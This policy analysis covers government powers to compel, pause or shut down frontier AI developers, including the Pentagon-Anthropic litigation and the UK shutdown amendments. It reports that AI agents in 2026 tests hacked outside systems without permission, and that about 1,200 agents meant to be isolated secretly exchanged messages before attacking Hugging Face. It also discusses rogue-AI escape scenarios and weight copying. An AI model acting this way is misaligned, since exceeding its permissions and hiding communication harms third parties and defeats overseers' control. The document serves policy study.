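Both laws let an official keep a supplier out of certain government contracts as a "supply chain risk". The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from the defense policy act for 2011, and only the Pentagon can use it. Congress worried that foreign enemies could tamper with technology made in global supply chains. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed with companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky in mind.

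| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Normally required, but officials can claim urgency |
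| Less drastic options | Officials must find that none is reasonably available | Same |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |

Before 2026 these laws had almost never been used. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one publicly reported use of either. In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued an order under the 2018 act against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order covered only intelligence agencies' contracts. No American company was known to have been designated, and no court had interpreted either law. The Pentagon can limit what it discloses about decisions under section 3252, so there may have been other uses that nobody outside the government knows about.

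Hegseth signed formal designations under both laws on March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted on March 2 that Hegseth's action would not hold up in court. They assumed he was relying on section 3252, and their prediction was right for the designation under that law, but the designation under the other law has so far survived.

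### The California case

Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, 27 days after the social media posts, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. According to Mondaq, the government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Hegseth's ban on private dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all", yet would not agree to an injunction against it. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

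On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the relief permanent. Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions anyway, and Lin held that it had not shown this.

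Lin drew much of her evidence from the government's own documents. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the posts. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's limits for about two years without calling them a supply-chain risk, and had given the company a high-level security clearance. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

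She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not contract terms that a supplier states openly. Michael had first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach the model once it was running on military systems, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no basis for that suspicion and noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

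The Pentagon had broken procedural rules as well. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon also never told Congress which less drastic measures it had considered.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The injunction mainly protected Anthropic's other business. The company had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns.

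### The D.C. Circuit case

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, since the United States was by then fighting Iran. The order did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude ran out around September 1, more than three weeks before the court decided that question.

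On September 25 the court upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the word "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to do certain things, and Katsas held that this counts as manipulating how the product works. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

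The majority had some evidence that this could cause trouble. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cites both tasks Claude had failed to perform for government users and the uncertainty over the overseas operation. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The refusals are fairly weak support for that fear, because the episode Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

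The majority also accepted that less drastic options were not reasonably available. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. They held that giving Anthropic a chance to respond after the designation was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

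The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and section 4713 to "any person". Their views of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had kept negotiating after the company published its views on AI safety. Lin thought the same negotiations made the claim of a security threat look false. One partial explanation is that she was also judging the two social media posts, which contain the clearest signs of hostility, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation.

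Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. In her view, the majority left contractors to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. National Law Review similarly warns that an ordinary software supplier could now count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying or push out an update.

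This is a strong objection to the majority's reading. Almost every software company decides what its product will not do, so a definition that ignores motive brings nearly all suppliers under the law. Officials must still find that no less drastic option is available, but this limits them little if courts accept a preference for a complete break as sufficient reason.

### The position in late 2026

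Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that potentially covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced whether it would rehear the case.

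For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it. It is less clear whether a contractor may run its payroll or hiring on software that includes Claude, so some may drop Anthropic's products altogether.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for weapons development. According to RedState's account of the court case, however, Anthropic permits weapons development and objects only to lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

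Other developers have dealt with the same demand differently. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Hegseth's post. It says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these limits are as strict as Anthropic's, it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted them but rejected Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein suggest that OpenAI's may be weaker, because the contract wording it published seemed to tie them to existing law and to Pentagon policies that the government can change.

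### How the three views fare

The ultimatum clearly counts against the view that unused powers work as threats. Hegseth threatened to use a specific power, set a deadline and did not get what he asked for.

Part of the reason may be that the Defense Production Act was an unusually weak threat here. An order under the Act would have taken from Anthropic roughly what Hegseth was asking it to give up voluntarily. Even if the company had been certain the order was coming, it would have gained little by agreeing early. By refusing, it kept the chance to win in court and could say it had never consented.

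The designation was a stronger threat because it could cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract. Anthropic still refused, and money was probably not its only consideration. It told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Refusing also had some commercial benefits. The D.C. Circuit's April order cited Amodei's remark that the company had climbed to second place in the App Store.

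Future threats may work better. Hegseth carried out one of his two threats and has so far won in the appeals court. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this kind of victory could keep a regulator's threats credible for years. But Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so it could clearly survive refusing, at least with Lin's injunction blocking the most damaging measures. A smaller company that depends on defense contracts might be less willing to refuse.

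This case gives little support to the view that unused powers fade. Hegseth used Section 3252 after about 15 years with no known use. Lin ruled against him because of the statute's text and his reasons for acting, not because the power had gone unused. The Act's stronger powers did stay unused, but that is weak evidence of fading because officials had an easier substitute. A designation needed only a short memo and some signatures, and it did not force Anthropic to do any work.

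The events fit the crisis view better, because the Pentagon used laws written with foreign saboteurs in mind against an American company in a contract dispute. But a crisis did not cause this. The disagreement had been building since the fall of 2025, and Hegseth made his threat before the war with Iran began. The war helped the government later, when the D.C. Circuit cited it as a reason not to suspend the designation. The Pentagon also had the obvious alternative of letting the contract end and buying from a competitor. In this respect the case resembles Trump's 2020 order to General Motors, and political display is a plausible motive in both.

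The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether a government would use such powers to make AI safer. The Pentagon wanted to remove a developer's limits, and officials who will punish a company for being too cautious may not want to punish one for being reckless. The restriction on Fable 5 in June, which the Commerce Department reportedly imposed through export controls, is a closer precedent for a safety measure, but it ended after 18 days.

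## Whether governments could and would use emergency powers on frontier AI

A government can limit access to a model fairly easily, as with Fable 5, when the developer controls the model and is willing to obey. Other orders could reach the company and still fail because someone else has a copy of the model or the people who understand it have resigned. Even when an order would work, officials might decide not to give it.

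### What an order would have to reach

An emergency order to a frontier AI developer would probably take one of four forms. A supply order would require the company to provide a model or computing capacity. An access order would require it to let officials test a model or inspect its work. A pause order would stop training or delay a release, and a shutdown order would stop a model that is already running.

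Data centers are the easiest target, because frontier models need tens of thousands of specialized chips in very expensive buildings. Many developers rent this computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could enforce rules by cutting off a developer's computing or disabling a dangerous system. According to the paper, billing records and basic hardware data would probably show whether a customer was training a frontier model and how much computing it had used. This information may be enough to police a pause, but not to check a promise to train more safely, because a cloud company can't tell what data a customer uses or which safety tests it has run without seeing the customer's code and data.

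Some developers run their own data centers, so the government couldn't stop them by ordering a cloud company to cut off their access. If one of these developers defied an order to pause, officials would have to send people into the data center or cut off its power.

Model weights are much harder to control because they are files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a thief or a disloyal employee copies the file before a shutdown order arrives, the model can keep running on somebody else's chips.

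A supply order is easier to enforce than a shutdown because the government needs only one working copy of the model, whereas a shutdown has to reach every copy. If 20 organizations hold copies and the government has a 95 percent chance of enforcing an order against each one, independently of the others, it would almost certainly obtain at least one copy but would have only a 36 percent chance of stopping all 20.

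A developer that obeys a government order may still be unable to reach every copy of its model. Anthropic showed in court that it could not reach Claude once the model was running on military systems. The Pentagon could switch off those copies itself, but if an allied government had a similar arrangement, the US government would need that government's help.

Staff who understand the model are another obstacle, because the government can't easily make engineers work on the servers it takes over. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, so researchers could resign rather than retrain a model on government orders. In 1918 the government could run the telephone networks because the companies' managers stayed in their jobs, but it could not count on AI researchers to do the same. Resignations would also weaken an order for access to a model, since officials might need the developer's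 help to understand what they were testing. They would matter least for an order to pause training, because stopping a training run takes far less skill than carrying one out.

An American order could reach a developer's servers abroad through its head office, much as the Dutch order reached Nexperia's foreign factories. The host country might object, though, and Nexperia's Chinese unit soon began operating independently. A British or European order would be weaker still, because it could not stop training in the United States. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with looser oversight unless several governments adopt similar rules. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances everywhere while allowing current, safe uses to continue.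 A national pause lasting years would probably need a treaty, but one lasting a few weeks probably wouldn't, since a developer could hardly move a large training run abroad in that time.

Whether governments could and would use emergency powers on a model depends most on whether its weights have been published. Once they have, officials can download the model and have little need for a supply or access order. A shutdown becomes nearly impossible because officials can't know who has a copy. They could still order large cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would reduce its use without ending it. A pause would have to come before publication to do much good.

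| Obstacle | Supply order | Access order | Pause | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs its own data centers | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Moderate |
| Others have copies of the weights | Minor | Minor | Serious, if they can train the copy further | Defeats it |
| Staff refuse to help | Defeats orders for new work | Serious | Minor | Moderate, since staff may know where copies are |
| Servers abroad | Minor, if one copy is at home | Moderate | Serious for a long pause | Serious if the host country objects |
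| Weights openly released | Order mostly unnecessary | Order mostly unnecessary | Too late for that model | Nearly impossible |

The hardest case would be an AI system that had spread around the world by copying itself; by then, an order to the developer would be of little use. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics, a global internet shutdown, and a specialized AI to fight the rogue one. All three might fail and could do enormous damage.

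### American readiness since 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They worked through three invented scenarios:

- A developer automates much of its own AI research, and the system improves so quickly that the company loses control of it.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model from an American developer and uses the model before adequate safeguards exist.
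- A company publishes a model's weights, and within a few months users find a cheap way around the safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

The researchers found gaps at every stage. Under President Biden's reporting order, then still in force, a developer that noticed a dangerous capability outside a formal safety test did not have to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to warn, and a senior official might not understand why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security threat.

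For the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the system and secure its weights within 48 hours. They cited no law authorizing the halt in their list of immediate steps, which is a large omission because it is doubtful that the American government has the power to order one. For the other two scenarios they concentrated on prevention, because nobody can take back weights once they are released. Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors inside the companies, an emergency office, and written plans with clear triggers that officials would practice in drills.

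A year later, participants in four exercises at the research organization RAND saw much the same problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how they played the president's senior security advisers. They first heard about a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

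The players thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected machines and had no plan to do so. They were mainly judging robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls, so their view is weaker evidence of the government's ability to close a developer's data center. They also expected to need help from AI companies, which have most of the expertise. Their preferred response depended heavily on who was to blame, since a Chinese attack might call for military action and a rogue AI for quick cooperation with China. About two thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials, so the exercises collected informed opinion and did not test the government's actual capacity.

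Biden's reporting order is no longer in effect, which makes detection harder. But the White House has set up a group through which AI developers and essential services share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. On October 4, 2026, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which gives it until the beginning of February 2027.

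The task force somewhat resembles the emergency office proposed in the 2024 study, but it was set up to coordinate and advise, and neither it nor the information-sharing group appears to have authority to stop a model. Geller notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that the project does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

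### Reasons for restraint

Governments increasingly depend on the AI companies they might want to command. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as afn.by's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам* reports, and civilian agencies use the models too. A sudden shutdown could therefore interrupt the government's own work. The Anthropic dispute suggests this worry is real but limited, since the Pentagon excluded the company despite depending on Claude, but gave itself 180 days to remove the model. Dependence also makes some orders more likely, because a government that badly needs a model has more reason to compel a company to supply it.

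Governments outside the United States may fear losing access to frontier models altogether. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that developers must allow independent testing of their models. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was then asked whether the law could require this. He replied that Britain might then lose access to frontier models, and that having "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having no regulation.

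Reynolds's argument is plausible for Britain, which is only a modest share of the world market. It is much weaker for the United States, which the leading developers would find it hard to leave. The argument also concerns a permanent legal duty. A company might accept a two-week emergency order that it would reject as a routine condition of doing business, although it might see the first such order as a sign of more to come. In that account, Reynolds named no company that had threatened to withdraw.

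Rivalry with other states discourages governments from pausing AI development, because a halt that binds only American developers gives Chinese ones time to catch up. Trump has said that being careful "doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. But the same rivalry gives governments a reason to order a developer to supply the military or protect its weights from spies.

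Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden both blamed the president's closeness to the technology industry for his limited response to the 2026 hacks. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support his 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. Closeness to the industry is hard to distinguish from rivalry with China as an explanation, because either would lead an administration to leave developers alone.

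### Reasons to act, and the 2026 incidents

Three things could outweigh this caution. The first is a visible harm, which makes inaction politically risky. The second is a company's refusal to cooperate, which gives officials someone to blame and fewer alternatives, though in earlier cases refusal was a very weak predictor of whether governments used their powers. The third is having a power that fits the problem and needs little preparation, which makes officials more likely to act.

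Incidents in 2026 partly test whether governments would use emergency powers on frontier AI. During tests that summer, AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside organizations' systems without permission. The targets included the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. No government is publicly known to have activated an emergency power in response.

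#### The United States

The White House first responded to the Hugging Face hack by monitoring the situation. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, an official said the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was doing so, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch* describes a law proposed that same week by two members of Congress that would let officials order a dangerous model disabled. They presumably did not think existing law clearly allowed this.

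The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, took the first federal enforcement step. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that by the end of September the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The new task force then said that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that it was unclear how the government would check compliance or what penalty a company would face. As of mid-November, the administration had still not announced a mandatory reporting rule.

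Ordinary criminal law fits these incidents badly. The main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly entered a system without permission, and nobody at the companies had told the agents to do so. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not use that law to bring charges. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replies that a company can hardly claim ignorance once its agents have done this several times. That argument is reasonable, but it helps prosecutors less with a first incident than with later ones.

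State governments used formal powers sooner, but only to investigate. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August to examine whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California issued a subpoena around the start of October, and Iowa led 15 states in asking for information. Delaware followed with a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

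Florida came closest to demanding a halt to frontier AI work. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from doing further frontier work without outside oversight. This was an ordinary court request, which OpenAI could contest before a judge ruled.

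#### Australia

Australia's government learned about its own incident too late for any emergency order to help. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics site in June, and the company identified the problem in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI waited until September 10 to report it, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The total delay of about three months supports the 2024 study's concern about detection, although that study was about the United States.

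Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a task force to review how the government handles such incidents, and the country's signals intelligence agency joined a forensic investigation. Albanese also warned of legal consequences, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to work with the government on how to report incidents.

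#### Britain

Britain's clearest test of visible harm was a cyberattack in late 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called "AI-enabled". It hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and some services were still offline a week later. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) describes the attack and a letter from the AI Security Institute as the moment when Burnham began to take AI seriously. He responded by promising to seek international safeguards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. An order to a developer might have done little against the attackers anyway, especially if they already had the model's weights.

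#### How well the reasons explain the responses

The accidental hacks gave governments only weak reasons to use emergency powers. The harm was small, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The developers were often slow to disclose the hacks, but they did not openly refuse to deal with them. Most governments also had no emergency power that clearly applied. Their restraint is therefore poor evidence of what they would do after a deadly attack, or if a developer refused to stop a model that was still causing damage.

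By contrast, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, before the hacks became public. The amount of harm may have mattered less than having a tool that officials already knew how to use, reportedly export controls.

### The planned EU investigations

The EU has the law that fits the incidents best. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents before announcing them publicly, and officials said at the time that they might follow up more formally, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

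In October the Commission asked both companies for details. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organizations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

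On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It is unclear from either account whether these were formal requests under Article 91 of the AI Act. If they were, the Commission has used the mildest of its new powers.

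The companies' best defense is probably the Act's exemption for pre-market research. The Commission could answer with Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, including those that arise during development, and to report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested the hacks might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption should be a stronger defense for a model the company never released than for one already on sale in Europe.

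Opening an investigation would also be politically risky, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The most likely penalty is a fine, which would leave European customers with the same models. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would be a much harder decision, since European businesses would lose a tool they use while the company could keep running the same kind of tests in the United States.

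## Whether legislatures should add new powers to stop AI systems

In 2026, British politicians debated whether ministers should be able to switch off an AI system in an emergency. They attached their proposals to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on how energy companies, hospitals and other essential services protect their computer systems. The Bill also covers large data centers, so it was a convenient place to propose this power.

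### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote the version that MPs debated. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let the Secretary of State, a senior minister, shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it.

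The clause said only that regulations "may" confer the power, so a government that did not want it could have chosen not to make any regulations.

If a government did make them, the minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the Bill covers
- an AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously
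- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to the country's security, defense or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The AI system must also be available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. That excludes a model that a developer is still training or uses only in its own research. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's founder, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The wording supports this only if the system was already in wide use and had already compromised something. The clause mentions superintelligent AI only as a subject for the reports that ministers would have to give Parliament every six months. The amendment might also not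 have covered the test agents that hacked Hugging Face, if they ran on an unreleased model.

The most unusual part of the clause would require data centers that train or run AI systems to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, setting up a secure channel for the minister's orders and holding regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

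Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime, but the clause does not expressly make it a crime to defy the shutdown order itself. The regulations could add a duty to obey it. Officials could close an operator's premises or turn off its systems themselves if they reasonably believed the operator was breaking the rules or might be about to.

The minister would have to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would not have to approve the shutdown, and the clause sets no limit on how long it could last.

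Computer Weekly reported that the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible, but the text requires written notice only after officials have acted. The notice must tell the operator that it can apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

These rights apply only when officials step in to enforce the rules, for example by closing the premises. An operator that obeyed the minister could rely only on ordinary judicial review, in which a court decides whether a decision was lawful, or on whatever rights the regulations gave it. This looks like a drafting oversight, because it would leave a cooperative company worse off than one that resisted.

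### The House of Lords versions

MPs debated the clause alongside about 20 others on June 16, 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They did not add it to the Bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a revised version that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled in the House of Lords that summer.

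His version placed duties on AI providers as well as data center operators, so a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company would also need shutdown equipment and drills. It set a maximum prison sentence of two years for failing to prepare. The emergency still had to involve a compromise that posed a catastrophic risk, but the AI system behind it could now be any system running in a data center, even one not widely available. A minister could therefore close a data center if an unreleased model running there had helped cause the compromise. Renumbering left the notice and appeal provisions pointing to the wrong subsections, which drafters could easily have fixed.

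Clement-Jones also proposed a stop power that did not depend on an emergency. It would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and suspend or restrict any that failed. The institute could act before any attack, once a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member, went further still. Her amendment would require the institute to approve certain AI products before anyone could offer them in Britain. Developers would have to show that a product was incapable of crossing several "red lines", such as evading shutdown or copying itself in ways that threaten data. That test is very demanding, because it is much easier to show that a model can do something than to prove it cannot.

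The summer's hacks influenced this debate. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. A shutdown power would not have helped during those days, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The institute's power to inspect might have been more useful, if inspectors had looked at the right system.

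### What the government proposed instead

The government rejected the shutdown clause in September. It may have thought the Bill already gave ministers enough authority. Clause 43 would let them direct regulated organizations to reduce a risk to national security, and a minister might argue that this covers closing a data center.

The government also proposed a new power over suppliers, "vendor-related directions", which appears in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister could order an essential service to restrict, modify or disable a supplier's product if it could endanger national security, wherever the supplier was based.

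A minister could therefore order an electricity company to stop using an American developer's model. This limited power to stop an AI system works through the customer, much like the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The developer could keep training the model and selling it to everyone else.

The vendor clauses had more procedural safeguards than the shutdown clause. A direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and ministers would normally have to consult both the customer and the supplier first. They would also have to publish a notice of each direction and report the number to Parliament every year. But on national security grounds they could skip the consultation, withhold the reasons, leave details out of the notice and order the recipient to keep the direction secret. In the worst case, outsiders might learn only that the government had given one direction that year.

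On October 19 the UK government tabled a separate amendment on AI to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a power to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalize those that refuse. The power could apply to a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data center used its model.

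On this description, the amendment covers information and testing rather than shutdown. It resembles the first steps of the EU AI Act but omits the final one, withdrawing a model from the market. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power very late, probably leaving only one day, October 26, to examine it properly. The objection is reasonable, especially since so much of the detail depends on later regulations.

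The Bill was not yet law in late October. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* places it at report stage in the Lords, and the Commons still had to agree to any changes made there.

### The Commons committee's proposal

In November the Commons business committee proposed a much stronger power to stop AI systems in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, according to a summary by SCL, a British technology law society. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British law, including the lack of any power to halt unsafe development or deployment.

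It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

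Unlike Sobel's clause, this power would cover a model before its release. It would also be more an ordinary regulatory power than a reserve power, since the regulator would deal with developers routinely. The committee warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, but the government has so far put more effort into the international work.

| Proposal | When it applies | Who decides | What it could stop |
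|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause | A widely available AI system has helped cause a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Data centers and the AI systems they run |
| Clement-Jones's shutdown clause | Much the same, but the AI system need not be widely available | Secretary of State | The same, with duties on AI providers too |
| Clement-Jones's institute clause | A frontier system fails safety standards and puts essential services at risk | AI Security Institute | Supply or deployment of the system |
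| Government's vendor directions | A supplier's product could endanger national security | Ministers | Use of the product by particular organizations |
| Government's October amendment | An essential service uses the developer's model | Government | Nothing directly; it covers inspection and testing |
| Commons committee | The risks are too high or nobody can control them | A new regulator | Training, testing, deployment and services |

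### The American bills

Members of Congress have also proposed powers to stop AI systems, in the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the Hugging Face hack, and in the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026.

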